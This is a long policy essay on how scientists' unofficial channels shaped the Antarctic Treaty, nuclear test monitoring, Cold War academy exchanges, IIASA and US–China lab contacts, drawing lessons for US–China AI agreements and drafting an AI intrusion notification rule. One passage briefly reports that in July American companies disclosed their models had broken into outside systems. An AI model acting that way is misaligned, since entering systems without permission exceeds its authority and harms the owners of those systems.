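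In 1948 the United States proposed running Antarctica jointly with the seven countries that claimed territory there. They could not agree, and the Soviet Union, which the plan left out, formally protested in 1950, according to a CIA report.

The IGY made the problem urgent by bringing Soviet expeditions to Antarctica, where they built stations in the sector Australia claimed. In *Antarctic Treaty*, Shapley traces the treaty's immediate origin to Australia's alarm. In September 1955 Richard Casey, the Australian foreign minister, told American and New Zealand officials that Soviet plans for regular flights to Antarctica were "most menacing". In March 1957 he asked the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to do something about the period after the IGY.

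Two months later, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)* (Boggs, 1957) gave the council's planners a draft policy on Antarctica. The policy aimed at a settlement that would keep the continent under American and friendly control and "exclude our most probable enemies". The drafters advised the United States to claim territory, but to wait until 1 January 1959 unless the Soviets claimed some first. They thought an earlier announcement might damage the cooperation among the IGY countries, which they called "highly satisfactory". At this stage the scientists' work affected only the date of the American claim, but the delay mattered because within a year Washington had chosen a different policy.

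### Stations, exchanges and SCAR

The twelve countries working in Antarctica used scientific bodies to decide who would build where. In Paris in July 1955, at the first International Geophysical Year conference on Antarctica, delegates unanimously accepted an Argentine and Chilean statement that the programme's arrangements were temporary and left every country's legal position unchanged. This assurance allowed claimants to tolerate foreign stations in their sectors. EBSCO's *International Geophysical Year* counts 48 bases. The Americans built one at the South Pole, and the Soviets built Vostok near the geomagnetic pole, deep in the Australian claim.

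Scientists also lived at each other's stations. In 1957 the American meteorologist Gordon Cartwright spent the winter at Mirny, the main Soviet base. His Soviet colleague Vladimir Rastorguev wintered at Little America, where an international team drew weather maps from the stations' radio reports. Neither man negotiated anything, but their daily experience showed each government that the other's base really was doing meteorology.

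The US Antarctic programme was clearly not purely civilian, since the armed forces did most of the work. More than 3,000 men took part in the US Navy's 1956–57 expedition (The Antarctic Sun, *IGY*, 2009). A visiting congressman later reported that each scientist needed ten military staff and $240,000 a year in logistics (House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, *Antarctica Report-1965*, 1965).

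The scientists began planning for the period after the IGY almost as soon as it opened. At a meeting in Stockholm in September 1957, ICSU decided that Antarctic research needed a permanent committee. It invited the twelve countries to nominate one delegate each and several unions to send their own. The Special Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), which later changed "Special" to "Scientific", first met in The Hague from 3 to 6 February 1958, with only New Zealand and South Africa absent. Under its constitution, SCAR stays out of political and legal questions unless asked for advice. It coordinates research that the national programmes pay for.

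SCAR soon became useful to diplomats because the Soviets did not intend to leave Antarctica. Gan (2009), in *Will the Russians abandon Mirny to the penguins after 1959*, traces Moscow's responses to the scientists' plans from the IGY to the founding of SCAR. By November 1958, the CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958) was predicting three new Soviet stations, for a total of eight or nine. Through SCAR, the Soviets could stay as members of a common programme, and Western governments could accept their presence without recognising any Soviet territorial rights.

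### Sixty secret meetings

On 3 May 1958, three months after SCAR's first meeting, President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries with IGY programmes in Antarctica to negotiate a treaty. Because he chose them by their scientific work, the Soviet Union could take part without anyone having to discuss its claim. According to Berkman's essay accompanying Beck's *Fifty years on*, Eisenhower had to overrule the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who objected to including the Soviets. Over the next eighteen months, diplomats from the twelve countries held some sixty secret meetings in the United States, in which SCAR had no seat.

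The formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. By then, according to Time's *Thaw Over the Ice*, three of the four active Soviet IGY bases stood on territory that Australia claimed. The delegates signed the treaty on 1 December, and it came into force on 23 June 1961, when all twelve countries had ratified it. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the American role, describes the ban on nuclear explosions as a consequence that the United States had not intended.

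### What the articles say and where they came from

For much of the treaty, the negotiators could describe a practice that already existed.

| Article | Rule | Precedent in the IGY |
|---|---|---|
| I | Countries may use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes. Armed forces may support research but may not build bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons. | Navies carried and supplied the expeditions. |
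| II | Freedom of research continues as it was during the IGY. | Countries worked in sectors that others claimed. |
| III | Countries exchange plans, staff and results as far as practicable. | Meteorologists wintered at each other's bases, and observations went to the World Data Centers. |
| IV | Nothing a country does under the treaty strengthens or weakens a claim, and nobody may make a new one. | The Paris statement of 1955 left legal positions unchanged. |
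| V | Nobody may explode a nuclear device or dump radioactive waste. | None. |
| VII | Countries may inspect each other's stations, and must give notice of expeditions, stations and military staff. | Countries shared plans but had no right to inspect. |

Article IV is the most inventive part of the Antarctic Treaty. A country that signs neither gives up its own territorial claims nor recognizes anyone else's. If a Soviet expedition worked in the Australian sector for thirty years, it would gain no title, and Australia would lose none by letting it stay. The United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Each side could truthfully tell its public that it had conceded nothing.

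Article VII had no model in the IGY. Each country with voting rights may name its own observers, who may enter any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica at any time. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* explains that the Americans insisted on the right to inspect alone because multinational inspections had gone badly in the Korean War. Herman Phleger, the lead American negotiator, told the Senate that the inspections would also provide practical experience for future agreements on nuclear testing and surprise attack, where Moscow was refusing inspectors.

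### The first inspections

New Zealand made the first Antarctic inspection in 1963, visiting two stations belonging to its American ally. In January 1964 two American groups visited the stations of six countries. The group that went to the Soviet bases included Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency until the previous year. According to *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the party flew 706 miles from McMurdo to Vostok on a plane that was also delivering equipment for a joint cosmic ray study, so its trip relied on the same cooperation it had come to check.

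Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, instructed the American inspectors in Antarctica to preserve friendly relations, and the United States published their findings. In 1980 a five-person American team visited six stations belonging to five countries. Scully, who led the team, reports in *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* that it found no violations and was received warmly at every station. By early 2024 countries had carried out 60 inspections, 17 of them American. The Soviet Union opposed inspections elsewhere and ran none of its own in Antarctica, but it let other countries inspect its stations there.

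The United States sought to limit inspection even in Antarctica. In 1961 a Navy ship asked what it should do if a foreign observer wanted to see its classified papers. Owen (1961) replied in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, proposing that observers could examine documents only as far as they needed to confirm that they were documents. This problem would be worse for an inspector of AI data centres, since nearly everything of interest there is information.

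The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because no country had much to hide in Antarctica. The practice was also slower to spread than Phleger had hoped. The Soviet Union did not accept on-site inspection of its nuclear missiles until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, and the Antarctic precedent was at most a small part of the reason.

The system still works between rivals. In 2020 an American team led by the CSIS paper's author inspected the station that China was building on Inexpressible Island. The team gave about 36 hours' notice, saw every part of the site and found no weapons. However, countries use their inspection rights unevenly. Australian observers inspected the French station Dumont d'Urville in December 2023, the first inspection there since 1995, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. Countries have neglected written notice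 even more. Only 10 of the 29 voting countries filed their annual report in each of the ten years to 2023, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022.

### Did science make the treaty possible?

The Antarctic Treaty itself offers evidence of the scientists' influence, since it refers to the IGY by name and its signatories were the countries that took part in the IGY in Antarctica. Vasily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, said that the IGY's cooperative framework had helped the conference succeed. He also credited progress in the Geneva test ban talks and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September. Beck thinks the timing was fortunate, since the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane five months later and relations collapsed.

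Officials from the period tended to be less sentimental. John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, thought that "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal reason for the treaty, and denied that the negotiators were altruistic. He thought the parties gained little from the treaty but each would have lost something without it. In July 1959 Henry Dater, an American official, wrote that "science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out". David Tyree, the retired admiral who had run American operations in Antarctica, told Congress that their real purpose was to keep the United States "in a preeminent position". Beck concludes that Antarctica mattered to governments mostly because they did not want a rival to have it.

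Comparing 1948 with 1958 helps to separate the two explanations. The territorial claims were the same in both years, and the United States wanted an international arrangement both times. In 1948 it tried to make one without the Soviet Union and failed. By 1958 the Soviets were living in Antarctica and could no longer be ignored, and the twelve countries had tested a working arrangement for a year and found it harmless. Strategic worry gave governments a reason to sign, but the IGY determined which countries were invited and provided much of the treaty's text. The IGY had also brought in the Soviet stations that caused most of the worry.

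States also gave up little by agreeing on Antarctica. The Boggs draft described it as having little or no present economic value, and military use was a remote prospect. The same scientists, with the same record of cooperation, probably could not have produced a comparable agreement about Berlin.

### War in 1982 and deadlock since 2022

Argentina and Britain, both original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty, went to war over the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Neither side fought south of latitude 60°, where the treaty applies. The last Argentine post to surrender, on Southern Thule, lay about 60 kilometres north of that line. On 14 June, the day the Argentine garrison in the Falklands surrendered, the treaty countries opened talks on Antarctic minerals in Wellington, and both Argentina and Britain attended. The treaty had given them a place to meet and a subject that neither wanted to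 bring into the war. Afterwards the British government sharply increased the British Antarctic Survey's budget, partly to assert its presence in the region, as Dater would have expected.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Antarctic Treaty's meetings have continued with both countries present. Some delegates walked out when the Russian representative spoke in Berlin that May, then returned to the agenda. New decisions are harder, because any voting country can block one. China blocked special protection for emperor penguins at the 2022 meeting. Russia and China have opposed voting rights for Canada, while Ukraine and its supporters have opposed them for Belarus. The related commission on marine life also works by consensus, and Russia and China have held up new protected areas there for years. A 2026 white paper from Kobe University notes that in 2025 the Netherlands,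 Australia and South Korea got greater transparency added to the treaty meetings' work plans, which commits the parties only to further discussion.

Whether older rules stayed in force depended on how they were written. The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, although many people, including one of its negotiators, believed that it would expire in 1991. A rule that spread the krill catch over several areas did have an expiry date, and it lapsed in October 2024 when members could not agree to renew it. A US–China agreement on AI should therefore stay in force until the two sides agree to replace it, because a renewal requirement would let either government end it without announcing a withdrawal.

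### Seismometers at Semipalatinsk

Antarctica held no military secrets, but in 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let it monitor the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site.

Underground tests were still legal, and the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably verify a ban on them. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake was difficult, but recordings at higher frequencies make it easier. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces a Norwegian record from September 1979 in which a distant earthquake dominates the lower frequencies but a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out clearly in the higher ones. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so the instruments have to be close to the test site.

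In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests and invited Washington to do the same. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that private groups could run a monitoring network. The NRDC's Thomas Cochran had been working on a similar plan and presented it at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement on 28 May.

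The agreement provided for three stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three around the American one in Nevada. Each would have seismometers in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says that the stations could detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, and puts the first year's cost at $2.4 million. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began with surface instruments. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) records that on the same day the Communist Party's leadership approved the project, put Velikhov in charge and told the party's propaganda department to promote it.

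The US government was less accommodating and would let the Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada locations only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the Pentagon's preferred measuring device. The Soviets declined, and did not reach the Nevada stations until 1988. Even so, the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used connections in the administration to speed up permission to ship the instruments.

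The clearest trace of the project in an official agreement is the naming of two of its seismic stations. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told the Senate that government money had replaced the NRDC's in 1988, after the partners had begun moving the stations to new sites. The verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons, then designated three seismic stations for American use, including Arti and Obninsk, which the NRDC and the Academy had set up. Cochran was describing his own project, but anyone can check the names against the protocol.

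The project's effect on the test ban is harder to establish. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credited the project with persuading several moderate members. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, also credits Gorbachev's moratorium and the measure's reciprocal wording, under which the United States would stop only as long as the Soviets did. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure before the summit in Iceland that October, and the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not impose a moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Negotiators finished a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it has not come into force.

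Opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban could accept better monitoring. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote that the more time people spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques, the easier it would be to "stave off" a ban. The seismologists had weakened the technical objection, but the administration's reasons for testing were never mainly technical. Similarly, if AI scientists show that an agreement on frontier models is verifiable, they should expect this to help officials who already want one, but not to remove nontechnical objections.

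### Tracing influence on the AI agreements

The strongest claim for unofficial talks on AI concerns the November 2023 summit near San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed to hold official discussions. A participant in one Track 2 series told the news site DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven planned results without such dialogues, because officials needed time to become comfortable with the subject. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American team met Pentagon officials before its May 2024 session and planned to report back afterwards. The participant spoke anonymously about their own work, and the article does not name the organisers, but the Pentagon meetings are consistent with the participant's explanation.

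The evidence for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks is weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these talks helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but they don't say how. If so, that groundwork did not reach the officials who attended, since the two governments arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

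The statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, about human control of nuclear launch decisions, has a more obvious source in official policy than in the scientists' dialogues. The United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear posture review. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match them. Newspapers had expected such a pledge at the San Francisco summit a year before Lima. None of the red lines that the International Dialogues on AI Safety drew up in Beijing in March 2024 mentions who decides to launch a nuclear weapon. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed AI and national security for five years and may well have made the idea familiar to officials on both sides, but no public document shows this.

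The 2026 agreements resemble unofficial proposals much more closely. On 8 May, six days before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed proposals by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, for official communication channels on AI risks, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. By late September the governments had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Both sides had also come to worry about non-state actors, the subject of a Brookings report earlier that year.

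But a resemblance proves little, because many outsiders had been asking for an incident line since at least 2024. The governments could have borrowed the idea from any of them, or from the hotlines they already had. Events also gave them a reason to act. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves attribute the change of mood to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which they say led the administration to consider reviewing models before release. Then, in July, American companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Without the unofficial talks, the governments would probably still have wanted a channel by September, but they might have taken longer to agree on its name and purpose.

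Unofficial talks plausibly played a modest role in the 2023 decision to start discussions. There is little evidence that they shaped the Lima statement, and their role in 2026 is unproven. Historians can say more about Antarctica and Semipalatinsk because both sides' papers are open, whereas nobody outside government has yet seen the equivalent papers on AI. A Chinese official's memo quoting a Track 2 draft, for instance, would be much stronger evidence of influence than similar wording in two public texts.

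### What helped results travel

In each case where scientists' ideas made it into an agreement, some participants already knew people in government. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser soon afterwards. Von Hippel (2013) recalls that when the Americans first dealt with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984, they did not know he belonged to Gorbachev's circle, so they had cultivated the right person by luck. An organiser can improve the odds by keeping in touch with several advisers before anyone knows which of them will have influence.

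Access to officials matters most where few people make the decisions. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) compares Soviet and Russian security policy and finds that foreign disarmament advocates and their Soviet allies considerably influenced nuclear testing policy in the 1980s. They achieved less after 1989, although they could campaign more freely. China's government is also centralised, and in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan argues that a dialogue there needs a "green light from the top". Access is easier to arrange on the American side. Ryan Hass, of the Brookings team, helped run Xi's state visit in 2015, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general in the Track 2 series that met in Thailand, had led the Pentagon's AI centre. Such people can brief former colleagues informally, but the participant who described this to DefenseScoop could only "hope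 the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

Having something that officials could adopt with little work also helped. The treaty's drafters could refer to the IGY instead of defining scientific freedom from scratch, and the test ban negotiators could name stations that already existed. In October 1991, at a workshop in Washington on dismantling warheads, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff proposed to a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that Moscow dilute weapons-grade uranium and sell it as reactor fuel. The idea was simple, and Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads between 1993 and 2013. Russia supplied about half the fuel that American reactors used and earned roughly $17 billion.

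Neff's proposal succeeded because both governments wanted what it offered. Russia needed money, and the United States wanted the uranium out of reach of thieves. Good technical work did not lead to agreements when a government did not want the result. Steve Fetter, of the University of Maryland, showed that traces in a reactor's graphite reveal how much plutonium the reactor has produced over its life. An American national laboratory confirmed that the technique was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. In 1989 Velikhov and Cochran arranged for scientists to test radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser. A detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from nuclear warheads 70 metres away. American negotiators had refused to include sea-launched cruise missiles in arms talks, saying that nobody could tell nuclear ones from conventional ones without intrusive inspection, and the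 demonstration did not change their position.

A scientific group on AI should therefore look for a decision that both governments are close to taking and write the text for it. The incident channel still needs a published threshold, and a group could offer one short enough for two officials to read in a meeting:

*If an AI system developed in one country enters a computer system in the other without permission, the first government to learn of it will notify the other within 24 hours. The notice will give the time, the system affected and whether the intrusion has stopped. This understanding remains in force until both sides agree to replace it.*

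The notification rule covers only incidents that neither country can investigate alone, and a notice would reveal little about the model. Neither government would have to slow its AI development. At the Brookings discussion that China Daily reported, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought principles and standards were more realistic. A notification rule is closer to those than to an arms treaty, so it should be easier to accept.

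Each side should give the text to its own officials in the same week, so that neither government suspects the other of having written it. Each should then ask its officials which words they could not accept. The scientists can work on an objection to the 24-hour deadline, for example, but not on a refusal to admit that the intrusion happened. If the group keeps dated copies of the drafts and replies, whoever next decides whether to fund such a channel will have better evidence than a resemblance between two documents.

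## Keeping contact going when relations break down

Scientists could need years to write and test a shared text on AI incidents, and relations between Washington and Beijing rarely stay calm that long. After a political shock, the organizers of a scientific channel can carry on, suspend joint institutional events while leaving individuals free to keep in touch, or stop altogether.

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint meetings with the Soviet Academy but let individual visits continue. An East–West research institute near Vienna kept operating through the 1980s after the US government withdrew its funding. American nuclear weapons laboratories ended their exchanges with China in 1999. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scientific bodies disagreed about whether to maintain contact with Russia.

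### How the academies' exchange worked

The exchange between the American and Soviet academies grew out of a government agreement on culture and education, signed in January 1958. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts that, at the Soviets' suggestion, this agreement left the academies to work out their own programme. The academies' presidents, Detlev Bronk and Alexander Nesmeyanov, signed the programme on 9 July 1959.

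Each academy was to send about 20 prominent scientists, at least half of them academy members, to lecture and see research during 1959–60. Annexes to the agreement listed further visits by subject. Seventeen Americans and 18 Soviets would go for a month each, and six from each side would stay five or six months to do research. The Soviets asked to study subjects such as automatic control and information theory, and the Americans chose subjects such as weather prediction and the conditioned reflexes of primates.

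The sending academy chose the visitors. It told the host at least three months ahead what each visitor wanted to study and where, and the host could accept or refuse. The sending academy paid salaries and international travel, and the host paid for lodging, medical care, local travel and research materials.

Both governments could still block a visit by refusing a visa, and Washington often held up exchanges on technology to win Soviet consent to cultural ones. Some subjects were too sensitive from the start. In 1959 the Americans proposed research on cold climates, which would have taken them near Soviet missile and radar sites. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) quotes a memorandum from the academy's archives in which an American geologist reported that the Soviets "froze up like permafrost".

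The academies renewed the agreement ten times between 1961 and 1979. By the mid-1970s each side was sending visitors for a total of 167 person-months a year, and by 1981 the academies had also held 23 joint workshops. In 1977 an American review panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton considered replies from more than 100 American participants. It concluded that the Americans had probably taught more than they learned, but that the programme was worth keeping because it let them follow Soviet science and raise human rights cases.

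### Suspending the meetings, keeping the people

In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Soviet government banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky for his political activities. Time's *Soviet Union* says he stayed there until 1986. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the American academy, whose members wanted a response. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reports that 29 physicists at Harvard and 56 at MIT telegraphed the Soviet Academy's president to warn that exchanges would suffer.

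In February the American academy's council voted by 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. Some of the three opponents apparently wanted tougher measures, such as a year's suspension, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The first meeting suspended was a laser conference in Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. It said that it saw "no long term national benefit" in adjusting exchanges to every political event, but that its members had repeatedly asked for action.

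American scientists disagreed about whether to take part in exchanges with the Soviet Union. John Imbrie of Brown University polled American climate scientists who had accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia that summer. One refused on principle and also feared for their safety. Another thought it important to keep personal contacts alive and avoid sliding back into a cold war. The State Department quietly offered them a way to withdraw, but four went. David Apirion, a microbiologist, spent a month in the Soviet Union in 1980 and was jailed for a night for openly visiting people whom the authorities had refused permission to emigrate. Apirion never took part again and condemned the exchanges as unethical.

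Individual exchanges still fell to about 50 person-months a year by the early 1980s, but the National Research Council attributes this decline to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the exchanges. The cuts reduced the exchanges more than the scientists' protest did.

The council also exempted arms control talks, because it thought the danger of nuclear war was growing. In May 1980, three months after the suspension, the academy formed a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, with 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces the secret Soviet file on what followed. The Soviet Academy wrote to the party's Central Committee that the American academy's foreign secretary saw the proposed talks as one way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. On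 16 December five party secretaries approved preliminary talks in Moscow. They ordered the Soviet Academy to clear its delegates and their instructions with the foreign ministry and the party's science department, then submit them for approval.

The Soviet side of this unofficial channel spoke under instructions from the party leadership, which also meant that the leadership wanted to hear the Americans' views. The two groups met in June 1981 and began regular closed sessions in January 1982. By early 1983 they were discussing a ban on antisatellite weapons, according to Physics Today. They had met 30 times by 2004.

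The National Academies describes the committee as a channel for a time when the two governments were not talking to each other about these issues. That description fits 1980 better than the next three years, because the governments negotiated over missiles in Geneva from November 1981 until the Soviets walked out two years later. By then, a second unofficial channel had opened. *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983), in the Federation of American Scientists' journal, reports that a delegation from the federation had held talks in Moscow with a committee of Soviet scientists led by Velikhov.

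The suspension did not free Sakharov. The council kept extending it until 1985, when it judged that its links with the Soviet Academy had become too weak for the Soviets to help on human rights. After considerable argument, it resumed full cooperation while Sakharov was still in Gorky. The two governments renewed their own exchange agreement, which had lapsed in 1980, at the Geneva summit in November 1985. The Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) notes the renewal with disapproval.

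Two features of the restart are useful to copy. The MacArthur Foundation and other donors supported work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues, and the academy received the money at the start of a ten-year period, so no annual budget dispute could end the work. Investment earnings increased the fund to more than $5 million. The 1986 agreement also contained a clause on "the environment affecting cooperation", which was vague enough for the Soviets to sign but gave the Americans a basis for raising human rights.

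The Soviet Academy then began to answer questions about persecuted scientists, but offered to intervene only for its former employees, who were less than a tenth of the people named on the American lists. In 1988 its president acknowledged at a Moscow press conference, with the American academy's president present, that many scientists had suffered improper treatment. The National Research Council, an arm of the American academy, calls this probably the most direct result of the academy's stand. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev had let Sakharov go home, and Soviet policy was changing for other reasons. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* had found earlier that changes in the number of visitors followed political events by about two years, and mostly reflected relations between the governments without altering them.

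### The institute near Vienna

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's staff proposed an East–West research centre, partly in the hope that contact would loosen Communist rule. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the six years of negotiation that followed, mainly from American documents. McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, began the talks for the Americans, and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the Soviet premier's son-in-law, led the Soviet side. Bundy's widely circulated written case for the centre left out the political motive and described a place to study problems that all industrial countries shared.

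In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans pulled out of a planning meeting at the University of Sussex because of tension over Berlin. The Western experts met without them and sent Moscow a report. Within days of receiving it, Gvishiani wrote that the Soviets were still interested. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had no visible effect on the negotiations.

Twelve national organisations founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in October 1972 at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. Its members were academies and similar bodies, not states, so East and West Germany could both join before they had recognised each other. The American and Soviet members each paid a third of the budget. An American directed the institute, a Soviet chaired its council, and the voting rules gave each bloc a veto.

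IIASA's founders kept the institute away from military subjects and secret research. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, assumed some staff worked for intelligence services, and he never locked the office. In 1981 the last issue of the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet who managed IIASA's external relations, of espionage connected with North Sea oil. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and returned home, saying that even an allegation could damage the institute.

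By then the Reagan administration was cutting the institute's funds. The administration's first budget halved the National Science Foundation's money for international programmes, and the foundation dropped IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it again, this time also citing national security. Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in March 1982 that the academy had reviewed the classified evidence and still wanted to remain in IIASA. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, refused, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland.

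So many reasons for the withdrawal are on record that the spy case's influence is hard to judge. McDonald found that some insiders thought the classified evidence fully justified the withdrawal, while others thought it embarrassed American intelligence. After five years of trying to understand the decision, the systems scientist Donella Meadows wrote that politics had never overridden science at IIASA until Reagan took office.

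In December 1981, former directors, alumni and other supporters of the institute had started looking for a way to keep the United States in it. When the National Academy gave notice, they turned to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate learned society in Massachusetts, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. That year it raised $1.15 million from private sources, or 57 per cent of the American dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

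The Soviets had almost left too. In 1982 their leaders decided to withdraw because some officials objected to paying when Washington did not. Gvishiani got party secretaries to lobby Guri Marchuk, the new head of the state committee for science, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, soon to become the Soviet leader, that they should stay. Britain's Royal Society did leave, citing the American withdrawal and a weak research plan, though it later retracted its criticism of the plan.

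The institute survived, but by 1987 the American member was paying only about half its share, and most East European members had cut their hard-currency payments to match. The US government would fund individual projects, but its security checks helped stretch each review to 14 or 15 months. The White House decided at the end of 1989 to return, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. McDonald thinks IIASA would probably not have lasted with only the two superpowers as members. He also found little sign that the understanding researchers gained there reached policymakers in any member country.

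### The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

While Keyworth was cutting ties with Soviet scientists, he helped build ties with Chinese ones. In 1980, as head of the physics division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, he had visited Fudan University in Shanghai and met people from China's nuclear weapons programme. This account comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), who took part in the contacts, directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and believes the contacts served both countries.

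The link depended on Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan who had befriended a future Los Alamos scientist in Copenhagen in the 1960s. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took home rock samples, which Los Alamos analysed, and a Chinese request for help with coded locks for nuclear warheads, which the Energy Department refused. Five Americans, three of them with ties to intelligence analysis, visited Lop Nur in 1990. What they learned about the site's tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

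Hecker went to China in 1994 and proposed cooperation on basic science, guarding nuclear materials and warhead safety. In July the State Department approved a formal programme, limited it at first to arms control and nonproliferation, and assigned officials from six agencies to oversee it. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), by a manager at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, describes a programme that was unofficial in form but took its authority from close supervision by both governments. The US government sent China no money. The Chinese turned down one project, a joint study of tremors from mining, partly because the data might have revealed the size of past nuclear tests.

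The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, in which the two sides showed a combined system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Hecker complains that Los Alamos had already lost its close relations with Chinese weapons scientists because of the supervision. The programme came under suspicion despite it.

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W88, a modern American warhead. In October 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox, which had been investigating the transfer of missile technology, began to examine the laboratories as well. The New York Times reported the suspected theft on 6 March 1999, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but a judge kept him in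 solitary confinement at their request. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still regards Lee's security violations as egregious.

In its public report, released on 25 May 1999, the committee said that China had stolen information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. In the passages that Di Capua (1999) quotes in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, the committee criticised the exchanges for letting Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions, which it said made the Americans easier to target. It did not identify a secret that had been passed at a workshop. Di Capua, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, replied that the programme had had controls from the beginning and that the committee had ignored them.

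The programme ended anyway. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that fifteen years later the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the two governments to revive it, starting with less sensitive work. The Cox committee's accusations against the laboratories did not close every channel, because some had other sponsors. Sandia's *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes the two countries working together to protect civilian nuclear material under a separate agreement. In 2016 they opened the nuclear security centre near Beijing. The American academy's arms control committee, which began talks with China in 1988, lists China's nuclear weapons establishment among its partners.

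### What to do about Russian members

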